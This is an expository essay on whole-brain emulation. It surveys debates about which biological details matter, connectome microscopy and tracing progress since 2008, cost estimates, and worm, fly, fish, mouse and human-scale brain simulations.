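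One of Block's arguments relies on a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, in which people briefly saw three rows of four letters. If a cue then directed them to one row, they could report three or four of its letters, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could report only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that people consciously see all the letters but can report only a few, so being conscious of something cannot be the same as being able to report it. Other researchers interpret the result differently. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory, not that it is true.

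His other evidence is chemical and has more to do with behaviour. A wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the other neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond. They can silence a whole circuit or switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, and in the roundworm they affect every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly bring on sleep or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections. Mandelbaum concludes that functionalists may have to look for the properties that matter below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. If so, emulation would need much more knowledge and data than its supporters claim.

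The effects of drugs and hormones are a very good argument against copying only the wiring, because they show that a connectome is incomplete. The argument is weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose more detailed models already include neurotransmitter concentrations. It also doesn't show that a model has to go down to the level of molecules.

Mandelbaum also argues that consciousness matters for whether a copy is useful. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so copies without feelings might want nothing and do nothing. Without desires, they might not even have beliefs. They would be giant calculators that nobody knew how to control, and making them useful would take another conceptual breakthrough.

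This step is much weaker. A hungry person looks for food because events in the brain move the person's muscles. An emulation that reproduced those events would send the same commands to its simulated body, whether or not it felt anything. Philosophers could still disagree about whether it really wanted the food. If the emulation left out the chemistry of hunger, it might do nothing, but the cause would be a missing biological detail.

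Consciousness matters far more to people who hope to live on as emulations. Mandelbaum asks whether a sluggish copy of an energetic person would still be that person, and the answer depends on theories of identity that no brain scan can test. But he accepts that emulation could produce intelligence without preserving anyone's identity. So his evidence about chemistry is relevant to when emulations could do useful work, but most of his argument about experience is not.

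### Finding the details by experiment

Zanichelli and colleagues agree that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Their candidates include glia, hormones and the spread of signalling molecules through tissue. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* acknowledges that there is no official list of the necessary details, then proposes one. But Zanichelli and colleagues regard which details are needed as "a strictly empirical question", which researchers can answer by building models and testing them against animals.

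They propose to start with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, and to collect data on wiring, activity and molecules from the same individuals. Their announcement, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, explains that whole-brain recording is already feasible in animals with fewer than a million neurons. Modellers could then build the most detailed model possible, remove one feature at a time and check whether the model still behaved correctly.

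If the detailed model works, finding a set of features that it needs takes patience more than insight. Ten tests could be enough for ten doubtful features. The search is much harder if the detailed model fails. Starting from a simple model and adding features could mean trying up to 1,024 combinations of the same ten, and none of them would work if the missing feature were one that nobody had thought of yet.

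The participants in the 2023 discussion take this danger seriously. When a simulation disagrees with the biology, researchers can check the simulator, then the scan, then the original recordings, and AI assistants could speed up all three checks. If everything seems correct, they have to work out what they overlooked, which takes deep understanding of the field. Endlessly adjusting parameters is also a danger, because a bad model with enough of them can fit the data very well.

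Sandberg has suggested a partial check in which researchers convert an artificial neural network that performs a known calculation into a realistic model of brain tissue, generate a fake scan of it, and test whether their software can recover the original network. This would expose faults in the scanning and interpretation, but not a biological mechanism that nobody had thought to include in the tissue model. Dalrymple prefers organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory, which contain real biology, including mechanisms researchers may not know about. Researchers could record an organoid's activity while it was alive, slice and scan it, and check whether a model based on the scan reproduced that activity. But organoids have no behaviour to compare with the model's. A worm does, but Thiergart is unsure how reliably lessons from simpler animals would transfer to larger brains.

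*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same report, identifies the main barrier as a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. If that is right, much of the apparent need for insight is a need for more measurements, which money can buy. In the full report, Zanichelli and colleagues write that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's parameters, because different settings fit them equally well. They recommend switching chosen neurons on or off with light and watching the effects, a method that laboratories already use. But they also call inferring a neuron's function from its structure an unsolved challenge, and copying large brains will depend on it, because nobody can record from every neuron in them. Researchers can use experiments on small animals to look for the missing ideas systematically, but they can't predict when they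 will find them.

### Copying behaviour only

A more radical proposal is to ignore most of the biology. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, a member of a workshop group called "Lo-Fi Uploading" suggests starting with a mouse. Cameras and sensors would record everything the animal did, and the recordings would train an artificial neural network to make a simulated mouse behave the same way. A second network would learn to predict the first network's settings from scan data. The commenter thinks this doesn't strictly require any neuroscience, although some would help in choosing the network's design.

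This avoids the question of which molecules matter. But the trained network could produce the right behaviour by any internal means, so it is a simulation, not an emulation. Like a language model trained on a diary, it might do well on whatever the recordings covered and badly on everything else. Recordings of brain activity would help because they contain more information about the causes of behaviour. Participants in the 2023 discussion still thought a network trained on brain recordings could easily go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

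Copying only behaviour also depends on AI, the technology that emulation was supposed to beat. Somebody would have to find a network design and training method that could learn from examples to think like a person. Anyone who had those could probably build human-level AI without copying a particular person.

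## Microscopy and neuron tracing: what scaling has achieved since 2008

Making the wiring diagram is the part of brain emulation that looks most like engineering. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged that electron microscopes already had the necessary resolution, if an emulation needs no more detail than level 5, the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron. The remaining work was to manage the tissue and data and scale the methods up to large brains. They also estimated how fast future machines would run, and these estimates can be compared with what laboratories have built since.

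### Making a connectome

Technicians pump fixative through an animal's blood vessels as they kill it, which preserves the brain's structure. They remove the brain, soak it in heavy metals such as osmium to make the cell membranes stand out, and embed it in hard plastic. A diamond knife then cuts it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. In some machines, the microscope photographs the face of the block before each cut, which destroys the slice. In others, a tape collects the slices so that researchers can return to them later.

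The microscope images each slice by sweeping a beam of electrons over it. Poor alignment of these images is one of the main causes of later mistakes. If the slices are 20 nanometres thick, a nerve fibre one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images, and the segmentation software has to follow it through all of them.

Segmentation programs make errors by splitting one neuron into pieces or merging two neurons into one. Proofreaders reattach the pieces and separate the merged neurons. This work is slow, and in mammals it has cost far more than the microscopy.

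### From a worm to a cubic millimetre of cortex

The first connectome, of the roundworm, took John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge years of tracing by hand. They combined images from several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that biologists then needed nearly 40 years to get from the worm to an adult fruit fly. The main results are these:

| Year | Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
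|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm, whole nervous system | about 300 | Complete |
| 2020 | Female fruit fly, about half the brain | tens of thousands | Complete for that half |
| 2024 | Female fruit fly, whole brain | about 140,000 | Complete |
| 2024 | Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ | about 16,000 | 104 neurons fully proofread |
| 2025 | Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | more than 140,000 | Complete |
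| 2025 | Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons proofread |

The largest complete map so far is of the male fly. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as covering every neuron in the brain and in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Laboratories have also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish. In one project, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a single fish and then scanned the same brain. They were still proofreading the reconstruction when Asimov Press described the project in 2026, and the full connectome was expected that year.

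The images of the two mammalian samples are impressive, but the connectomes are mostly unfinished. Software has found 523 million synapses in the mouse sample. By September 2024 people and programs had made 1,046,656 corrections to its reconstruction, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, and most of its neurons still had not been properly checked. The mouse sample is also only about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, and the human sample is about 0.00007 per cent of a human brain.

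As of 2026, nobody has mapped a whole mammalian brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme that gave $150 million to 11 projects over five years. Harvard leads one of them and the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, leads another. Each aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in the agency's priorities seem to have disrupted the Harvard project in early 2025, although the technical work appears to be continuing without the agency's money. According to Asimov Press, the programme aims to map a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033.

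Progress has been slower than Sandberg and Bostrom expected. They thought a detailed map of the connections within cortical minicolumns, which are narrow vertical groups of neurons, would be possible "in the very near future".

### Faster microscopes

As a near-term goal, Sandberg and Bostrom considered mapping a circuit spread through about 10 cubic millimetres of the visual cortex, the volume that the Harvard and Allen teams are now attempting. At their chosen resolution, the block contains 8 × 10^15 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Their best candidate for an imaging method in 2008 recorded about a million voxels a second and would have needed more than 200 years to image the whole block. They proposed imaging only the thousandth of it that contained the circuit.

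For whole brains, they looked to the semiconductor industry, which was developing machines that draw circuits with many electron beams at once. They thought a microscope with 1,000 beams, each recording a million voxels a second, could be built within ten years.

The best machines today have 91 beams, each about 40 times as fast as the forecast assumed. At its peak, a machine records 3.6 billion voxels a second, more than three times the predicted speed. But machines also spend time changing samples and under repair, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate an average of 100 to 200 million voxels a second. That is a tenth to a fifth of the forecast speed, though still 100 to 200 times the speed in 2008. At that rate, one machine could image the 10 cubic millimetres in 15 months to two and a half years.

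Twenty of these machines could image a whole mouse brain in about four years at the higher speed, while at the lower speed forty machines would be needed. For a human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom imagined 1,000 microscopes finishing in under four years, assuming that only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution. A thousand of today's machines, at their higher average speed, would take about 17 years under that assumption, and more than 170 years if all the tissue needed full resolution. One advanced machine costs between $500,000 and $10 million, so a thousand would cost between $500 million and $10 billion, and governments have made larger purchases.

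Storage needs have turned out much as expected. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a scanned human brain might fill about a zettabyte (a billion terabytes), and suggested deleting images once software had analysed them. The current estimate is 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with roughly 16 zettabytes of storage in the world. Compression can shrink the scan data by a factor of up to 128 without spoiling the tracing.

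Imaging therefore fits the description of an engineering problem well. The machines use the same physics as in 2008, and they became faster because manufacturers added beams and made each beam faster. The forecast assumed too many beams and no downtime, but it was right about the kind of progress.

### Tracing and deep learning

In 2008 people still did most neuron tracing by hand, which took one or two hours per cubic micrometre. A mouse brain contains about 500 billion cubic micrometres, so tracing one by hand would have taken at least 250 million working years.

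Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed software that might replace this labour. Some programs searched for the edges of cells, some reduced shapes to skeletons, and others started inside a fibre and followed it. Many relied on a programmer's description of a nerve fibre, usually as a cylinder, and were liable to fail where a branch carried small spines or touched its neighbours. One group had done better by training a program on real examples. Sandberg and Bostrom expected few problems with basic image handling, but called identifying cells and synapses a research challenge.

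Learning from examples succeeded, on a scale that the 2008 review did not foresee. Deep learning trains artificial neural networks with many layers, in this case on tissue that people have already traced. A flood-filling network, for instance, starts at a point inside a neuron, predicts which surrounding voxels belong to the same cell, then moves outward and repeats. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) says that machine learning made it possible to reconstruct everything in a millimetre-sized sample, but that large connectomes still need proofreading to remove splits and merges.

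Researchers have since applied the same methods to proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a model that finds 90 per cent of the necessary joins in the male fly with 20 per cent of the effort. Its developers also ran it on a million loose fragments that nobody had examined, and it attached 200,000 of them reliably enough to need no human check. This raised the completeness of the map's connections by only 1.3 percentage points, because the fragments were small and people had already dealt with the important ones.

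Mouse tissue is harder to trace. *RoboEM* presents a program that follows a nerve fibre by steering along its middle. The program fully replaced human annotation in several analyses of samples 100 to 150 micrometres across, but cubic-millimetre samples, which have much longer fibres, still needed a lot of human work.

The largest reported improvement comes from Google's PATHFINDER. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested the system on every axon, or outgoing fibre, in a volume of mouse cortex. It first cuts the image into fragments and proposes many ways of joining them. A second network, which sees a larger area, then checks whether each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. The system reduced errors tenfold compared with earlier methods and made proofreading up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain.

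Asimov Press gives the new speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of one person's time, checking a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work. The new speed is at least 67,000 times that of hand tracing in 2008, although checking a computer's work is easier than drawing every membrane. The result comes from unusually good images, and Zanichelli and colleagues want to see it confirmed on other data.

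### Enlarging and labelling the tissue

Light microscopes are cheap and show colour, but the wavelength of light limits their resolution to about 200 nanometres, four times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres. Sandberg and Bostrom listed some ways around the limit, all of which were meant to let the microscope itself resolve smaller details. One could resolve 50 nanometres but damaged the tissue, and another was sharper but slow.

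Expansion microscopy, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2015, enlarges the tissue itself. Technicians soak it in chemicals that form a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. When they add water, the gel swells evenly and pulls the tissue apart. If the tissue expands to sixteen times its original width, a fibre 50 nanometres wide becomes 800 nanometres wide, large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope.

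Zanichelli and colleagues describe the best demonstration so far, a method called LICONN that Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025. Using a standard microscope, the team imaged about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in six and a half hours and traced the neurons about as accurately as electron microscopists do. They also labelled proteins that showed the type of each synapse and where direct electrical contacts joined cells. Electron microscopes produce only grey images, which miss most of this information, so expansion also supplies some of the molecular detail that critics say a wiring diagram lacks.

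At the speed of the demonstration, one LICONN microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 for a 91-beam electron microscope. A different light microscope, which costs $175,000 to $250,000, already records voxels 56 times as fast as LICONN, but at a resolution much too coarse for tracing every neuron. Nobody has yet given it LICONN's resolution without losing speed, but if somebody could, seven of them could image a mouse brain in about a year.

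Protein barcoding is another approach to tracing. Viruses carry the genes for a set of harmless marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron produces a random subset of them. The idea goes back to Brainbow, a 2007 technique that gave neurons about 100 distinguishable colours. A recent version called PRISM, from the non-profit E11 Bio, uses 18 proteins, which allows 262,144 combinations in principle. Technicians expand the tissue fivefold and stain it for a few proteins at a time. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if the tissue between them is damaged or missing. In a piece of mouse hippocampus, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour and matched fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

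Getting the viruses into every neuron is difficult. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins. This is acceptable in a laboratory mouse, but making a barcoded copy of a human brain would require infecting the brain of a living person.

### Known techniques or new inventions

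The record since 2008 supports the claim that copying a brain needs only engineering for imaging, but only partly for the other steps. With more money in 2008, researchers could have bought more electron microscopes and eventually scanned a mouse brain, but they could not have traced its neurons. Hand tracing was the only reliable method, and no budget could have extended it to a mammal's brain. The tracing programs of the time were not obviously going to improve enough. Tracing, one of the hardest steps in copying a brain, needed a better way of recognising shapes, which came from AI research. Brain copying has therefore depended on progress in AI, although it was supposed to arrive before human-level AI.

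Expansion microscopy is also a new invention, and an ingenious one, but it is not an insight in the strict sense, because electron microscopes could do the same job at a higher price. Barcoding is closer to the steady refinement that Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind, because it extends a technique that existed when they wrote.

None of these inventions required anybody to understand how the brain works, which supports the argument that copying one needs only engineering. The inventors had a clear goal, to tell one neuron from the next, and they could count their errors against tissue that people had traced. Problems like this seem to get solved once enough capable people work on them. But nobody in 2008 could have predicted when deep learning would arrive, so "only engineering" is too simple a description of what mapping a mammalian brain has involved.

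### The price of a mouse brain and a human one

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects in flies and larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, a 165-fold fall. The comparison probably understates the progress, since a fly's neurons are more elaborate than a worm's.

Mammalian neurons are still expensive because they are larger and have more branches. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron, and Asimov Press estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. A billion-dollar connectome budget would allow about $14 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons, or just over one cent for each of a human's 86 billion. To reach rounded targets of $10 and $0.01, costs would have to fall another hundredfold for the mouse and a hundred-thousandfold for the human.

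The $1,000 figure leaves out imaging, but it is probably too high for an average neuron. Such estimates tend to be based on the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, while about 52 million of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are very small.

According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, and could take 17 years. The proofreading works out at $100 to $300 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues say only that proofreading would cost upwards of a billion dollars.

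Maximilian Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay and is one of Zanichelli's co-authors, now thinks the same map could be made in about five years for $100 million. This is at least 70 times cheaper than the Wellcome estimate, and PATHFINDER accounts for most of the difference. If proofreading became 84 times cheaper, Wellcome's figure for it would fall to between $83 million and $250 million. That could still use up the whole budget, and Wellcome's imaging would cost at least another $200 million. The $100 million estimate therefore also depends on expansion microscopy making imaging much cheaper, and on proofreading becoming more automatic than PATHFINDER has made it.

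Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions, and later ones in the tens of millions. The higher figure is easier to believe, since nobody has yet run the new methods together on a whole brain. Even if that figure is several times too low, a mouse connectome would cost about as much as a large scientific instrument.

Schons multiplies the mouse figure by about a thousand to estimate that the first human connectome would cost roughly $100 billion, and each later one tens of billions. If the mouse methods work at that size, mapping a human brain is an engineering problem in the sense that more money and machines would be enough. Lowering the cost to a billion dollars would probably take further inventions as useful as expansion microscopy or PATHFINDER.

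## From wiring diagram to working simulation: worm, fly, mouse and human

Even if a connectome cost nothing, researchers would be far from a working copy of a brain. They would have to find the synapse strengths and update rules, and then show that the resulting model behaves like the animal. The claim that emulation needs only engineering is most doubtful for these steps. The longest test of that claim has been in the roundworm, because biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986.

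### The worm

The 1986 map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly between cells. Like other wiring diagrams, it leaves out the strength and effect of each synapse, so modellers have had to guess or borrow these values. OpenWorm, a community-run project begun in 2011, had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels and filled the gaps with values from related channels in other animals. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version its developers described in 2018, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so nothing the worm touched or smelled could affect its brain.

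BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds sensory feedback. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and a body whose 96 muscles push it through simulated fluid. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its developers checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and estimated the rest from their functional groups. A program then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together in much the same pattern as in living worms. The simulated worm follows a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag. When the developers removed its synapses or gap junctions, it moved forward poorly, so the wiring does contribute to its movement.

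BAAIWorm's success is still narrow. The program could give a synapse whatever effect best reproduced the recordings, even if that effect didn't fully match the real synapse's transmitter. So the model may produce the right overall activity through the wrong internal steps, which would make it a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. It also covers fewer than half the neurons and only one kind of behaviour.

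Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring diagram. The networks could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The team extrapolated from how quickly the errors shrank as they added data, and estimated that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms.

### Missing data or missing understanding

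Critics of emulation often ask why anyone should expect a copy of a human brain when nobody has copied a worm's. Schons answers in Asimov Press that the data needed to copy a worm's brain do not exist. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so computing power was never the obstacle. But the best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes at a time. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current tracking program can follow. Biologists also could not switch on chosen worm neurons with light until 2005.

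Others think the field does not know what to measure. In 2026, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington published *The digital sphinx*, a critique of brain models. One of its reviewers wrote that biologists generally cannot say which quantities a model needs, or in how much detail, and called this a deep, unsolved problem. If so, a laboratory could spend years taking measurements and still miss the most important quantity.

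An experiment by Randi and colleagues in 2023 gives some support to both views. They stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, partly because neurons release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can reach cells with no synapse between them. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and biochemists have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no simulation that includes them. Modellers who relied on the connectome had therefore left out an important part of the system, which suggests that they were missing some understanding. But researchers found the omission by measuring the worm's brain, without needing a theory of how it works.

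The missing-data explanation is the stronger one so far, because nobody has yet built a worm model from complete data and seen it fail, but it remains a hypothesis. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed testing it by stimulating and recording the worm's neurons until they knew how every one turns inputs into outputs, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from those results still failed, missing data would no longer be a good explanation.

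The worm may also be a worse guide to larger brains than its size suggests. Few of its neurons are thought to fire spikes, the brief all-or-nothing pulses that most neurons in flies and mammals use. It also relies heavily on signals outside synapses. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so combining measurements from many animals is risky. A fly has nearly 500 times as many neurons but has been easier to model in some respects.

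### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of an adult fly into a model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Its voltage V rises when input I arrives and otherwise leaks back towards a resting value:

dV/dt = (V_rest − V + I) / τ

The constant τ sets how fast the voltage changes. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each time neuron j fires, it changes the input to neuron i in proportion to a weight:

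w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i in the connectome, and s_j is +1 if j's transmitter excites and −1 if it inhibits. Software had predicted the transmitters from microscope images. W is the strength of a single synapse, which is the same throughout the brain.

The team fitted only one number, W. They set it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the mouthparts reached about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then activated other taste neurons in the model, and the touch neurons that make a fly clean its antennae, and compared the results with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions. It also revealed that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

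This is the best evidence so far that a brain model can work without a theory of what the brain is doing. Nobody programmed in an account of feeding, and a very crude rule for neurons was enough. Accurate wiring also mattered. Earlier models covered about 15 per cent of the fly's neurons, and their connections were guessed from cues such as the distance between cells. Those models were poor at predicting what particular neurons do.

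But feeding and grooming are short, well-studied responses, and the team used one of them to set W. Each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, so the score does not measure how closely a simulated neuron follows a real one over time. The model's neurons stay silent until a stimulus reaches them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation, leaves out gap junctions and cannot learn.

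Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's visual system, with 64 cell types and about 45,000 neurons. They fixed the connections using partial connectomes but did not know how strong the synapses were or how quickly the cells respond, so they found these values by training the network to detect movement in clips from an animated film. The trained neurons showed known properties of real ones, such as a preference for movement in one direction, although the team had not trained them to match recordings. The model did much worse with the wrong wiring or the wrong synapse signs (excitatory or inhibitory).

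The training worked because the team already knew that this part of the brain detects motion. This knowledge of function, which emulation supposedly needs very little of, replaced measurements that nobody had made. The approach would be hard to repeat for a region whose purpose is unknown.

### Giving the fly a body

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, connected his brain model to a virtual fly body in 2026. The chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

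The company's more modest technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a repeating cycle. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and the activity of a few output neurons becomes commands such as "turn" or "walk". The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands from its brain to its body, but Eon's engineers used only a few and set by hand how strongly each affects movement. The visual activity shown in the video has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

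Ready-made controllers, rather than the brain model, move the legs. Other researchers had trained these controllers to imitate real flies, and they turn a command to walk into coordinated movements of all six legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, but Eon's model includes none of them. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed when it finds sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. The demonstration therefore adds little to Shiu's earlier evidence about the connectome, though joining the two models was useful engineering.

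Brunton's team made a similar point by connecting a model of the worm's connectome to a fly body. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to train a network linking the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to the body this way might also make it walk. Shiu largely accepted the criticism and suggested calling Eon's fly a digital twin or an embodied model.

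The sphinx experiment has weaknesses too. Its reviewers wanted the team to try a random or scrambled network, and noted that a worm's circuits already produce rhythms that could help with walking. Brunton's team also had to design their own version of the task, because Eon had not published its methods in full. The experiment is still a good warning for anyone who trains a connectome to produce behaviour. For example, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* (2025) describes a network with the fly's wiring that makes a simulated body start walking, go straight and turn. To show how much the wiring contributes, the network has to outperform one with the same number of connections in the wrong places.

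Better maps should help researchers model the link between brain and body. A connectome published in Nature in June 2026 traces how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, it challenges the idea that behaviour is controlled centrally, because many local circuits work together. If that is right, a model that sends a few commands from the brain to a trained body leaves out much of the fly's control system.

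Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain or emulated a fly's, so Eon is very unlikely to meet that deadline.

### Predicting activity in fish and mice

ZAPBench, a benchmark from Lueckmann and colleagues, uses brain activity from the young zebrafish that Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded before scanning its brain. The recording lasts about two hours and has roughly one image of the brain per second. The fish, with its head held in place, tried to swim while watching moving patterns and flashes of light. A program is given a short stretch of activity and must predict the next 30 seconds for every neuron. Its score is the average size of its errors.

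The team also trained a network directly on the three-dimensional video. It did better than methods that follow each neuron separately when given only a little of the preceding activity, but about the same when given more. Predicting far ahead was difficult, especially in a visual task left out of the training data. Extra training on two other fish did not help. The recordings are also about 100 times too slow to follow the fastest neurons.

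These programs don't use the fish's wiring, so they are not attempts at emulation. They will become more useful when the connectome of the same fish is ready, because researchers can then measure how much the wiring improves the predictions. In a smaller, encouraging experiment, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in a zebrafish brainstem and built a very simple model with weights based on synapse counts. Although the wiring came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 others.

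In mammals, modellers have had to guess much more. The Swiss Blue Brain Project built a detailed model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The project had no connectome to copy, so its software filled a virtual block with neurons, joined them where their branches came close, and removed connections until the density matched real tissue. The model's spontaneous activity and its response to a moving whisker resembled a living rat's. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model is realistic only in a statistical sense. Its connections were not copied from an individual rat, so it could not hold any rat's memories.

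The Allen Institute's model of mouse visual cortex (Billeh and colleagues, 2020) relies more on measurements from the circuit it represents. It contains about 52,000 detailed neurons, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The team adjusted the connections until the neurons fired at realistic rates. The model led to several predictions about the wiring, and other laboratories confirmed some of them. But a model can fit one kind of data well and still be wrong about the circuit. When researchers later compared the model's electrical currents in different layers of the cortex with recordings, the two did not match, and they had to change the model's connection strengths and add feedback from other areas.

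Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted the activity of mouse visual neurons without modelling the circuit. They trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching natural films, and it predicted responses to new films. The network's core, trained on eight mice, also worked for other mice after the team retrained only the inputs and outputs. This is an impressive simulation of part of the visual cortex, but the network's internal connections do not reproduce the wiring of a mouse's brain.

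### Eighty-six billion neurons without a wiring diagram

The largest brain simulation so far comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain and covered about five minutes of brain time.

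The team inferred the wiring from scans of one author. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) gave the density of neurons in cubes three millimetres wide, and a related method that tracks water moving along nerve fibres gave the chance of a connection between any two cubes. Each cube contains nearly two million neurons on average, so the scans could not show which of them connect. Asimov Press estimates that the model also has only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses per neuron as a real brain.

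The researchers adjusted the model's synapses to fit brain scans taken while the person looked at pictures and rated their emotional effect. The simulated and real signals had a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model's predictions of the emotional ratings correlated with the actual ratings at 0.66. These scans measure changes in blood oxygen over millions of neurons, and a vast number of different circuits could produce the same changes.

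An earlier Japanese model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, reproduced an eye-movement reflex but ran 578 times slower than real time. Both projects show that simulating as many simple neurons as a human brain has is a matter of scale. Neither is a copy of anybody's brain, although the Fudan project used one man's scans.

### Why many models fit the same recordings

A small example shows why wiring and recordings together may not be enough. Suppose a neuron receives signals x₁ and x₂ from two others, with weights w₁ and w₂, so that its total input is:

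w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If the two neurons always fire together, x₁ equals x₂, and the recordings show only the sum of the weights. If the sum is 3, the weights could be 1 and 2, or 5 and −2. In the second case, one neuron inhibits the cell, but both models fit every recording perfectly. Their predictions differ only when something new makes one neuron fire without the other. Researchers can therefore find out which model is right by switching off one neuron, but not by making more recordings of the same behaviour.

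A connectome shows that both connections exist, and the transmitters may show that neither weight is negative. But the weights could still be 1 and 2, 1.5 and 1.5, or countless other pairs. Real neurons also have thresholds, delays and many types of ion channel. One setting can compensate for another, so quite different settings can produce similar activity, as Eve Marder's work has shown.

Stimulating neurons one by one can remove much of this uncertainty in small animals. A fly's brain contains about 20 billion ordered pairs of neurons, far too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues therefore propose using the connectome to test only the pairs joined by a synapse, which are about 0.01 per cent of the total, or two million. This assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other, which is often false in the worm.

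The method cannot cover a whole mouse brain because light scatters in the tissue, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons, just over 1 per cent of the mouse brain, and sample each one about twice a second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible.

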